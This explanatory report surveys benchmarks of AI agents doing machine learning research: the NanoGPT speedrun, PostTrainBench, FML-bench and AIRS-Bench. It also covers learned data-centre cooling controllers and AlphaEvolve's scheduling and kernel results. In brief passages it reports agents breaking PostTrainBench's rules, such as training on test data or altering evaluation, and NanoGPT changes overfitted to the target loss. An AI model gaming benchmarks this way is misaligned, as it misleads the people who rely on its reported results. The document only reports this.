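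The agents were more competitive at smaller budgets. METR measures this with what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
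|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR also thinks its harness was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. It expects a better harness would achieve the same improvements more cheaply but probably not raise the largest speedup much.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two newest models' changes and judged about 70% of them good enough to include. These accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included two that depended too closely on the exact target loss. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the data loading but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

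Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* found a similar pattern over a longer stretch of the contest. It gave agents about 2.7 days on one eight-chip machine, without internet access, to match five months of human progress. The agents recovered 9.3% of that progress, according to a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website. Intology tested Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Claude Code and Autoresearch, a system by Karpathy that ran 700 experiments in two days, according to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (Fortune, 2026). All three spent most of their computing power on tuning settings and rarely tried new algorithms.

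A better result may already exist. A June 2026 post by Yiping Wang, listed on Backlist's *@ypwang61*, credits a group called Recursive with cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3% gain and about twice what METR's best agent achieved. The post does not give the cost or the number of failed attempts, so the result is hard to compare with METR's.

### The optimiser track

Agents have come closer to the human record, and for a time beaten it, on the optimiser track, a newer version of the contest. Entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and the initial weights. They try to reach the same loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. The time each step takes doesn't count, so better training methods can improve a result but faster code can't.

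Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of runs in the spring by Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents used idle chips on the company's cluster and together did about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

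This was a real record, though the margin was only 2% and the agents had considerable help. They could read other people's public submissions, and both final solutions relied on methods from them. Claude Code found one of the most useful methods, a Muon variant called Contra-Muon, only because it looked at the latest submissions after Prime Intellect restarted it. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or steer an agent away from a method it was stuck on. Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for direction despite instructions to continue, much as Opus 4.8 stopped early on Anthropic's training-code test. In a separate run, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

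In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a more controlled experiment, with 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim, which the contest had not yet accepted, was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
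|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of the same model with the same harness were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is well within that variation, as was Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 after the first day. Fable 5 later pulled clearly ahead, reaching its best result after 8.7 days, compared with 2.9 days for Opus 5.

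Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the gaps in their results mainly to how well they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and removed components that had stopped helping. They also retested rejected ideas once the rest of the program had changed, which in one case saved Fable 5 another 31 steps. A test of coding alone would miss these experimental skills. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) still classes the speedrun among tasks with a fixed metric and an automatic check.

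GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in the spring experiment but stopped at 3,234 in the August one. In the spring it had far more computing power and occasional human guidance, so internet access cannot explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that the spring record owed a lot to ideas that people had recently published.

Even the strongest models produced no fundamentally new method in August. Prime Intellect cannot tell whether this is a limit of the models or a result of how the contest works. But by METR's count, people made most of their progress on the main track with imported and adapted ideas, so an agent that only recombines known methods can still make a lot of progress while some of those methods remain untried. This may be why agents have done better on the optimiser track, which opened only in 2026, than on the main track, where entrants had already spent almost two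 years making the obvious improvements.

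## Tests of training and improving a model

In a speedrun, entrants compete to train a model to the same loss in the least time or the fewest steps. Other benchmarks fix the time and computing power, and score the agent on the quality of the model it produces.

Tests of training and improving a model cover parts of AI research that speed tests leave out. An agent that has to make a model better at mathematics, for instance, may need to find its own training examples. It also gets noisier feedback. It can check a program's speed by rerunning the program, but checking a new mixture of training data takes another training run and another test, and a small rise in the score may be luck. The mathematics competition AIME 2025, which one of these benchmarks uses as a target, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

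### MLE-bench and Kaggle medals

OpenAI researchers published an early test of this kind, MLE-bench, in 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. In each one, the agent receives a dataset and a scoring rule, trains a model and submits its predictions. The testers compare the result with the scores of the people who entered the competition, so they don't need to collect new human scores. An agent wins a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned one.

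Later systems with more advanced harnesses reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions, about 35 of the 75, as Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *PostTrainBench* (2026). That figure comes from work published in 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so the best current score is probably higher.

If agents came close to winning a medal in every competition, MLE-bench would no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. Such results would show that agents can match successful competitors when somebody else has prepared the data and chosen the metric. They would be weaker evidence about AI research, because Kaggle competitors often publish their solutions and a model may have seen them in training. An agent can also use methods and pre-trained models that did not exist when people entered the competition, which makes a medal easier to win.

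### How PostTrainBench works

PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do. It covers post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers turn a base model into a useful assistant. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it often fails to follow instructions or answer in the required format.

Rank and colleagues give the agent one base model, one target benchmark, one H100 chip and ten hours. The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Pairing each model with each of the seven target benchmarks gives 28 combinations.

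The agent gets no starting code or training data. It can search the web, download or write examples, use any training method and test its model along the way. It is not allowed to train on the target benchmark's test questions, change the evaluation script or submit a different model. A second AI system checks the agent's code. Some runs broke the rules, and any run that does so receives the untrained base model's score.

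In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent found a public dataset of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that overlapped with the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. It then tracked down a missing file that had stopped the trained model from loading, and measured a score of 29%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37%. The run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. The agent recovered well, but it lost more than half of its time because it misjudged how much data it could train on.

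### PostTrainBench scores

The reference point is each developer's own further-trained version of the same base model. Rank and colleagues first average an agent's results on each benchmark over the four base models, and then combine the seven averages. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 ÷ (developers' score − base model's score)

so a benchmark on which the developers gained little counts for more. These weights have a convenient consequence. The share of the overall gap that an agent closes is the same as the plain average of its seven normalised scores, with the developers' version as the reference solution.

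The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5% and the developers' versions 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6%), GPT-5.2 (21.4%) and GPT-5.4 (20.2%) came next. Scores typically varied by 1 to 2.5 points between repeated runs, so the order of these agents is uncertain.

The table shows Opus 4.6's results by benchmark. The third column gives the base model's score without any training but with a few worked examples in its prompt.

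| Target benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
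| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Most of the gain over the base model is less impressive than it looks, because adding examples to the prompt raises the average to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from function calling. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than the examples. The GPQA result is also weak. The questions are multiple choice, so a model that had learned only to answer in the right format and guessed at random would score 25%, about the same as the trained model.

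Rank and colleagues acknowledge this and expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Getting near 50% would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or distillation (training a small model on a stronger one's output). Agents rarely tried these methods. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training on examples of good answers, and focused on changing the data and settings. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

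In three cases, agents beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version. Another agent-trained model, based on SmolLM3-3B, reached 91% against the developers' 84%, and a third beat Google's version on GPQA by 33% to 31%. The developers used far more computing power, typically thousands of chip-hours for this kind of training, but they were building a general assistant, while the agent could give up every other ability to do well on one test. None of the tasks requires a model that is good at several things at once. *PostTrainBench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the final score as a measure of broad post-training competence, which is true in the sense that the agent has to handle many separate tasks.

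PostTrainBench also has no baseline for a human engineer working with one chip for ten hours. The 28-point gap is measured against the developers' versions, which expert teams produced with large budgets.

Scores rose quickly between model generations. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet improved from 9.9% to 16.4% and Claude Opus from 17.1% to 23.2%. Newer versions of both models have since been released, so 23.2% is best read as an early 2026 result.

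### Typical results, best results and use of time

An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, measured this by running seven models in the Claude Code harness three times on each of 36 tasks, 756 runs in total. Each task has a time limit of between 2 and 12 hours and starts from working but deliberately inefficient code. Scores are normalised against an expert's solution.

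Only seven of the tasks involve developing a model, for example by selecting training data or predicting the next frames of a video. Of the others, 15 involve speeding up software systems, ten are puzzles and four involve code for Nvidia chips. The table shows the overall results and those for the seven model-development tasks.

| Model | All tasks: average | All tasks: best of three | Model development: average | Model development: best of three |
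|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.833 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.623 | 0.738 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.645 | 0.819 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.567 | 0.806 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.614 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.529 | 0.750 |

The models differ much more in their typical results than in their best ones, so weaker models can evidently find good solutions, but not reliably. On model development, the highest and lowest averages are 0.256 apart, while the highest and lowest best-of-three scores are only 0.097 apart. Kimi K2.7 Code has the second-lowest average on these tasks but the third-highest best result.

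Whether the average or the best result matters more depends on the cost of another run. GPT-5.5 cost about $16.50 per run and Opus 4.7 about $90, before any discounts for repeated input. Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost about $50, and the best of the three scored 0.772 on average, higher than a typical single run of Opus 4.7. Picking the best of several runs works when a program can score every attempt cheaply. The average is the better guide for large experiments, because a company can't launch a frontier training run three times and keep the best.

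Li and colleagues also found that agents rarely had trouble producing working code. On the model-development tasks, they scored 0.985 out of 1 for this, the highest of the four groups of tasks. But they scored only 0.743, the lowest of the four, for keeping improvements and recovering from setbacks. Part of that measure is the final score divided by the highest score during the run, so an agent that reaches 0.8 and finishes at 0.6 gets 0.75 for that part. The rest depends on how fully and quickly the agent recovers after a change makes things worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, keeping only about 80% of its best score on average across all 36 tasks.

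Some agents also left much of their time unused. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 stopped after an average of 66 and 70 minutes, respectively, although even the shortest limit was two hours. Gemini's first version reached 84% of its eventual best score, and it produced only two or three scored versions per run. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best and improved over about ten versions. Their final averages were almost the same, so the final score alone doesn't show how differently they worked.

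Agents behave similarly on PostTrainBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, although the limit was ten. Claude Opus 4.5 used more of the time but stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to improve until the end. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. A longer limit doesn't help an agent that ends its run early, as Anthropic also found with Claude Opus 4.8 on its training-code test.

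Experience from earlier in a run generally helps. Li and colleagues restarted agents near the midpoint with the same code but without their memory, notes or comments, and compared their next version with the original agent's. For six of the seven models, the version made with memory scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher on average. One exception was a run on a cryptography task, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro tried a stronger algorithm once, measured it as slow and dropped it. The restarted agent tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original. The best agents on the NanoGPT optimiser track avoided this mistake by retesting ideas they had rejected.

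### Search strategy

An agent's results also depend on how it decides what to try next. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) isolated this in *FML-bench* by giving six research agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. The benchmark has 18 tasks in ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and learning from little data. Each agent starts from an established method and has 100 steps to improve it, where each step is a run of the validation test. The testers then take the version that did best in validation and score it on test data the agent has never seen, to guard against changes that only suit the validation data.

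The simplest strategy is greedy search, which Karpathy's Autoresearch uses. The agent keeps one version of the program, makes a change and undoes it unless the score improves. In tree search, the agent keeps many earlier versions and can start a new branch from any of them. The most elaborate agent in the comparison, The AI Scientist v2, uses tree search in four stages and keeps a journal of its results. Its average improvement was 0.193, compared with 0.192 for Autoresearch, on a scale where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores. Another tree-search agent, AIRA, tied for last with 0.132.

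Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes improve the result, and gets stuck when few do. This would fit the slow progress of Autoresearch and other agents on the heavily tuned NanoGPT code. They built an agent that begins with greedy search and branches out once it stops improving, and it scored 0.208. Its lead is small given that the experiment had only three runs per task, and they designed the agent after seeing the other results, so the explanation still needs to be tested on new tasks.

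The number of tokens an agent used had almost no correlation with its final improvement (−0.005, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Agents that made their first improvement early tended to have better final results, with a correlation of −0.29 between the step of the first improvement and the final result. The second correlation combines all 18 tasks, however. An easy task allows both an early improvement and a large one, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between tasks rather than between agents.

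### Tasks without starting code

Most of these tests provide a working program or an established method to improve, but *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) provides neither. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine learning papers and include answering questions, predicting the properties of molecules and forecasting time series. The agent receives a description, the data and the scoring script, and has 24 hours on one H200 chip to write everything else. It isn't told the best published result or how the researchers achieved it.

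That published result counts as 1, and the worst result from any agent counts as 0. The scale between them is logarithmic, so halving the distance to a perfect score always adds the same amount to the score. Suppose the worst agent reaches 50% accuracy, the published method 95% and a new agent 90%. A linear scale would give the new agent 0.89. AIRS-Bench gives it 0.70, which better reflects that it makes twice as many errors as the published method.

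The first results, from February 2026, used older or smaller models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. A little over half of the runs produced a valid submission, and the best agent averaged 0.40. Search raised the smaller gpt-oss model's score from 0.08 with a single attempt to 0.40 by letting it test and improve its solutions over many rounds. Some agents used the harness from MLGym, an earlier benchmark of 13 tasks in supervised learning, reinforcement learning and algorithmic reasoning. In that harness, the agent always revises its latest version and never returns to an older one. One model scored slightly higher with this harness than with greedy tree search (0.30 against 0.29), but GPT-4o scored much lower (0.18 against 0.31).

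Agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks in at least one run. One of these tasks involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The published method adapted a single language model and reached 90.5%. The agent trained two models, used a third, simpler model to combine their predictions, and reached 93.1%, which is good engineering with well-known techniques. On another task, the published result was 85%, from 2020, and the agent reached 88% by adapting a newer language model. The best published score on a little-studied dataset can be easy to beat, so a score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has advanced the field.

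In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) report a higher average of 0.684 with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also changed how the agent checks its solutions during the search, so the newer model may not account for the whole improvement over 0.40.

They then tested whether an agent can recognise a good experiment before running it. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model chose which to run by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. This raised the average score to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748 if the extra runs had taken no time, so pilot experiments achieved about 70% of the possible gain. With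 or without pilot experiments, the agent reached the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. Choosing experiments is one of the research skills that training-code tests measure least directly, and a fairly small model did it better than chance here.

### Working towards a given goal

In all these benchmarks, the testers choose the goal and the metric. The agent may have to decide which data to use or which experiment to run next, but it never has to judge whether the problem is worth solving or whether the metric reflects what matters. Such judgments are a large part of real post-training. Developers have to improve reasoning, coding, safety and many other qualities in the same model, decide how much of one to give up for another, and notice when a higher score doesn't mean a better assistant.

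A fixed metric also gives agents little reason to invent anything if known methods already score well. Li and colleagues took the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 classify them by originality. The largest group, 44%, added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three solutions, or 1.2%, still counted as novel after people checked the candidates. One was Kimi K2.7 Code's method for predicting video frames, which estimated how each part of the picture was moving and shifted the previous frame to match. All three used familiar components in an unusual way.

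The true number of novel solutions could be somewhat higher than three, because people reviewed only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled as novel. The three came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0. Opus 4.7 had the highest scores but produced none of them. Three cases are too few to rank the models by originality, but they provide no evidence that models with higher scores on a fixed goal produce more new ideas.

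## Data-centre cooling, job scheduling and chip code

Many data-centre goals, such as using less power for cooling, leaving fewer machines idle or making a kernel run faster, can each be measured with a single number. Google has used AI to make several such improvements in its working data centres and has published their effect on the whole system, so readers can compare the gain on one component with the overall gain.

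### How cooling works

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to carry outdoors. In a liquid-cooled data centre, coolant flows past the chips and warms up. A heat exchanger beside each cabinet passes the heat to a second loop of water. Pumps send this water to a cooling tower, where fans blow air through it and some of it evaporates. When the outside air is too warm or humid for the tower to cool the water enough, many sites also run chillers, large refrigeration machines that use a lot of power.

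A controller chooses target water temperatures and flow rates, known as setpoints, and can turn chillers, pumps and fans on or off. The best setting for one machine depends on the others. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a cooling plant for large buildings where running two chillers instead of one took more power when the buildings needed about 200 tons of cooling, but less when they needed 800 (a ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat). Similarly, producing colder water in the cooling tower takes more fan power but can save even more power in the chillers.

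Most sites make these choices using fixed rules that engineers wrote. It is hard to write rules that are close to optimal for every combination of weather, demand and equipment wear, so a controller that learns from the site's own data may do better.

Any controller also has to operate safely, keeping chips from overheating and water pressures and flow rates within the range the equipment can handle. The plants that Luo and colleagues worked on had 59 limits on the controller's settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. A program can enforce limits on settings by rejecting forbidden ones. Limits on future temperatures are harder to guarantee, because the controller has to predict the effects of its choices.

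### What a cooling saving is worth

The usual measure of a data centre's efficiency is its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power it draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.10, a site whose computers use 100 megawatts (MW) draws 110 MW. The other 10 MW go to cooling, electrical losses and other overhead.

Suppose cooling takes 7 of those 10 MW. A controller that cuts cooling power by 40% saves 2.8 MW, or about 2.5% of the site's total, and lowers the PUE to 1.072. If the site can't draw more than 110 MW, the operator can now run 110 ÷ 1.072 = 102.6 MW of computers, 2.6% more than before. This calculation includes the power needed to cool the additional computers.

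The extra computing is available only if power limits what the site can run. An operator still waiting for chips would save on electricity but couldn't run more experiments.

Even with a perfect controller, if cooling took no power, this site's PUE would be 1.03 and it would have room for only 6.8% more computing. At a less efficient site with a PUE of 1.50 and 40 MW of cooling, the same 40% cut in cooling power would make room for about 12% more. As with Anthropic's training code, the gain depends on how much waste there was to begin with.

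### Google's cooling controllers

DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory, announced its best-known cooling result in July 2016. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended settings to a data centre's operators. Neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors predicted the site's future PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommendations likely to break a safety limit.

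To measure the effect, the team switched the recommendations on and off at one live site. Cooling used 40% less energy when the system was on. The announcement includes a chart of a typical day but doesn't state how long the test lasted or how the team allowed for differences in weather and computing load.

The second figure in the announcement is a 15% reduction in "PUE overhead", the part of the PUE above 1. A reduction of that size would lower a PUE of 1.10 to 1.085. Cooling probably made up about three-eighths of the overhead at Google's site, since cutting that share by 40% would reduce the whole overhead by 15%. If cooling had the same share in the 110 MW example, the 40% cut would save 1.5 MW instead of 2.8 MW and make room for only 1.4% more computing.

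Operators told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted the effect of many possible settings on energy use, and sent the best safe ones to the site. The local control system then checked them against its own limits. The AI system discarded any action with low estimated confidence, and operators could switch back to the old rules at any time.

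The improvement over the sites' historical performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attribute to additional training data. These figures are not directly comparable with the 40% from 2016, because Gamble and Gao measured the electricity used per ton of cooling, compared it with past performance instead of switching the system on and off, and kept the controller within a narrow range of settings for safety. They plotted a twelve-month average, which evens out some of the effect of the seasons, but a comparison with the past can't separate better control from other changes at the sites.

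Luo and colleagues ran a more careful test at two sites that were not data centres, in partnership with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between a learned controller called BCOOLER and Trane's rules. The team excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within limits on temperatures and other measurements about as often as the rules did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the 9% site as a university campus and the 13% site as a mixed-use commercial building.

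These savings are smaller than the ones Google reported for its data centres, but they come from a much stronger comparison. Trane's rules were also a demanding baseline, because engineers had tuned them before the trial. BCOOLER saved the least when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because a controller has few choices when equipment is near its maximum capacity. A data centre that trains models around the clock might therefore save less than a partly occupied building, unless it has plenty of spare cooling equipment.

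The survey treats the Trane trials as field experiments, not as proof of lasting, widespread use. It also does not classify Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a first-hand public source showing that it was more than predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible settings and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say their algorithm, BCOOLER, is similar to the one in Google's data centres. The difference between reinforcement learning and predictive control is small in practice, because BCOOLER also predicts the energy use of up to 100,000 combinations of settings and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted use among those that look safe.

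Engineers at DeepMind, Google and Trane designed these controllers and spent a lot of time working out the limits and cleaning the data. The results are evidence that machine learning can make computing cheaper, but not that an AI agent could do the engineers' work.

### LC-Opt: a simulated cooling system

Testing controllers on real equipment is slow. A plant that records its sensors every five minutes produces only about 300 examples a day, and Luo and colleagues could not compare different versions of BCOOLER in the time they had. A simulation avoids both problems and can't damage equipment. An early example is *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018), which reported that a controller trained for a simulated data centre achieved a 22% improvement over the simulator's built-in controller.

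*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed benchmark built on a simulation of the liquid cooling at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The controller can change the temperature of the water returning from the cooling towers. In each cabinet, it can also change the coolant's temperature and flow and open or close the valves that divide it among groups of servers.

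LC-Opt mainly scores a controller on the percentage of time that the servers stay between 20 and 40°C and on the average power that the cooling towers use. A controller has to do well on both, since it could save power by letting the servers overheat. The baseline is a set of rules based on the industry's ASHRAE Guideline 36.

Naug and colleagues replaced the rules with learned controllers one part at a time, in a small system with two towers and five cabinets:

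| Controller | Time between 20 and 40°C | Cooling-tower power |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 76.9% | 237 kW |
| Learned control of towers only | 79.2% | 246 kW |
| Learned control of cabinets, without valves | 64.9% | 218 kW |
| Learned control of cabinets, with valves | 77.1% | 217 kW |
| Learned control of both | 78.2% | 218 kW |
| Both, with shared controllers | 90.5% | 207 kW |
| Both, with shared controllers and separate valve outputs | 95.6% | 207 kW |

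The best version used 13% less tower power than the rules and kept the servers in range much more of the time. Replacing only one part of the rules sometimes made the system worse. When a learned controller ran the towers but the rules still ran the cabinets, tower power went up, which Naug and colleagues attribute to the rules opening and closing the valves too aggressively.

Most of the improvement in temperature came from the controller's design. In the "shared" versions, one learned policy handles every cabinet and another every tower, so the system doesn't need to learn each one separately. The last version also has a separate output for the valves, whose openings must add up to 100%. This helped it learn to send more coolant to the servers producing more heat, though it sometimes left the least busy group slightly too warm.

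The saving in power is less certain than the 13% suggests. With another standard learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, the same design kept the servers in range for 84.3% of the time and saved only 5%. The saving also varied when Naug and colleagues applied the original controller to larger systems without retraining it:

| Cabinets | Time in range: rules | Time in range: learned | Tower power: rules | Tower power: learned |
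|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.9% | 96.3% | 390 kW | 389 kW |
| 15 | 68.2% | 86.2% | 549 kW | 561 kW |
| 20 | 75.3% | 94.1% | 923 kW | 871 kW |
| 25 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 1,382 kW | 1,110 kW |

The learned controller was always better at keeping the servers in range. Its effect on power use ranged from a 2% increase with 15 cabinets to a 20% saving with 25. On the 25-cabinet system, the baseline used far more power than the learned controller, but it kept the servers in range more often than it had with five cabinets. Even so, Naug, Guillen-Perez and colleagues (2025) wrote in slides for a conference talk on LC-Opt that the baseline's performance "collapses" on the larger system.

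LC-Opt also includes controllers based on language models. Naug and colleagues fine-tuned small language models, including a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, on the recorded decisions of a trained controller. The fine-tuned Qwen model achieved lower average server temperatures and lower tower power than the rules, and than language models given only a few examples in their prompts. It also did better than the original controller. Naug and colleagues think the extra training step smoothed out some of that controller's erratic decisions. A lower average temperature doesn't necessarily mean more time in range, because a server can also be too cold.

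Unlike the rules or the original controller, a language model can explain its decisions in words, which might help operators trust it. The explanations are not always complete. In one case, an expert reviewer agreed with the model's reason for raising the coolant temperature but noted that the explanation left out how the model divided the coolant among the servers.

The language model in this experiment learned to imitate a controller that people had already designed and trained, whereas agents in the NanoGPT speedrun had to find better programs themselves. LC-Opt could be used for a similar test, since an agent could write a controller, run it in the simulation and revise it. A good score would still need confirmation on real equipment, because the simulation doesn't model heat within individual chips or sites that mix air and liquid cooling. Naug and colleagues want to test more kinds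 of weather and AI workloads. They also propose running a controller in "shadow mode" before it takes over a real plant, so that operators can compare its output with the existing system's.

### AlphaEvolve and job scheduling

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announces a system of the same name that uses language models to write improved code. Two Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests run and score each new version. The system stores the results and uses the better programs as starting points for the next round of proposals. Engineers choose the problem and write the tests.

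One of these problems was job scheduling. A program called Borg assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres, and each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processors are free, no other job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing between machines that have room for a job. For each machine, let *c* be the job's processor needs as a fraction of the free processors, and *m* its memory needs as a fraction of the free memory. The rule it found gives the machine a score of

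−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The other two favour machines where the job would take up similar shares of the free processors and memory.

For example, a job might need 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 10 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.2 and the score is −2.4. Machine B has 10 processors but only 10 gigabytes free, so *m* is 0.8 and the score is −5.25. Borg picks machine A, which still has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes for other jobs. Machine B would have had 8 processors but only 2 gigabytes left.

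Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then deployed it across its data centres. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This gain is measured against the rule Google had been using until then, so it is an improvement on a working system rather than on deliberately poor starting code.

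Engineers can read and debug the rule because it is a one-line formula. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for this reason and because it gave better results. The rule is also fairly safe, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. But it balances ordinary processors and memory across all of Google's services, so the 0.7% doesn't translate directly into 0.7% more AI chips for research.

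### A faster kernel and Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into smaller blocks, or tiles. Large tiles may not fit into the chip's fastest memory, while small ones can waste time moving data, and the best size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses a good tile size for any shape. The search used half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and engineers kept the other half to test the rule.

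According to Google DeepMind, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The reduction in training time is much smaller because training involves a lot of other work, including other kernels and communication between chips, that the rule did not speed up.

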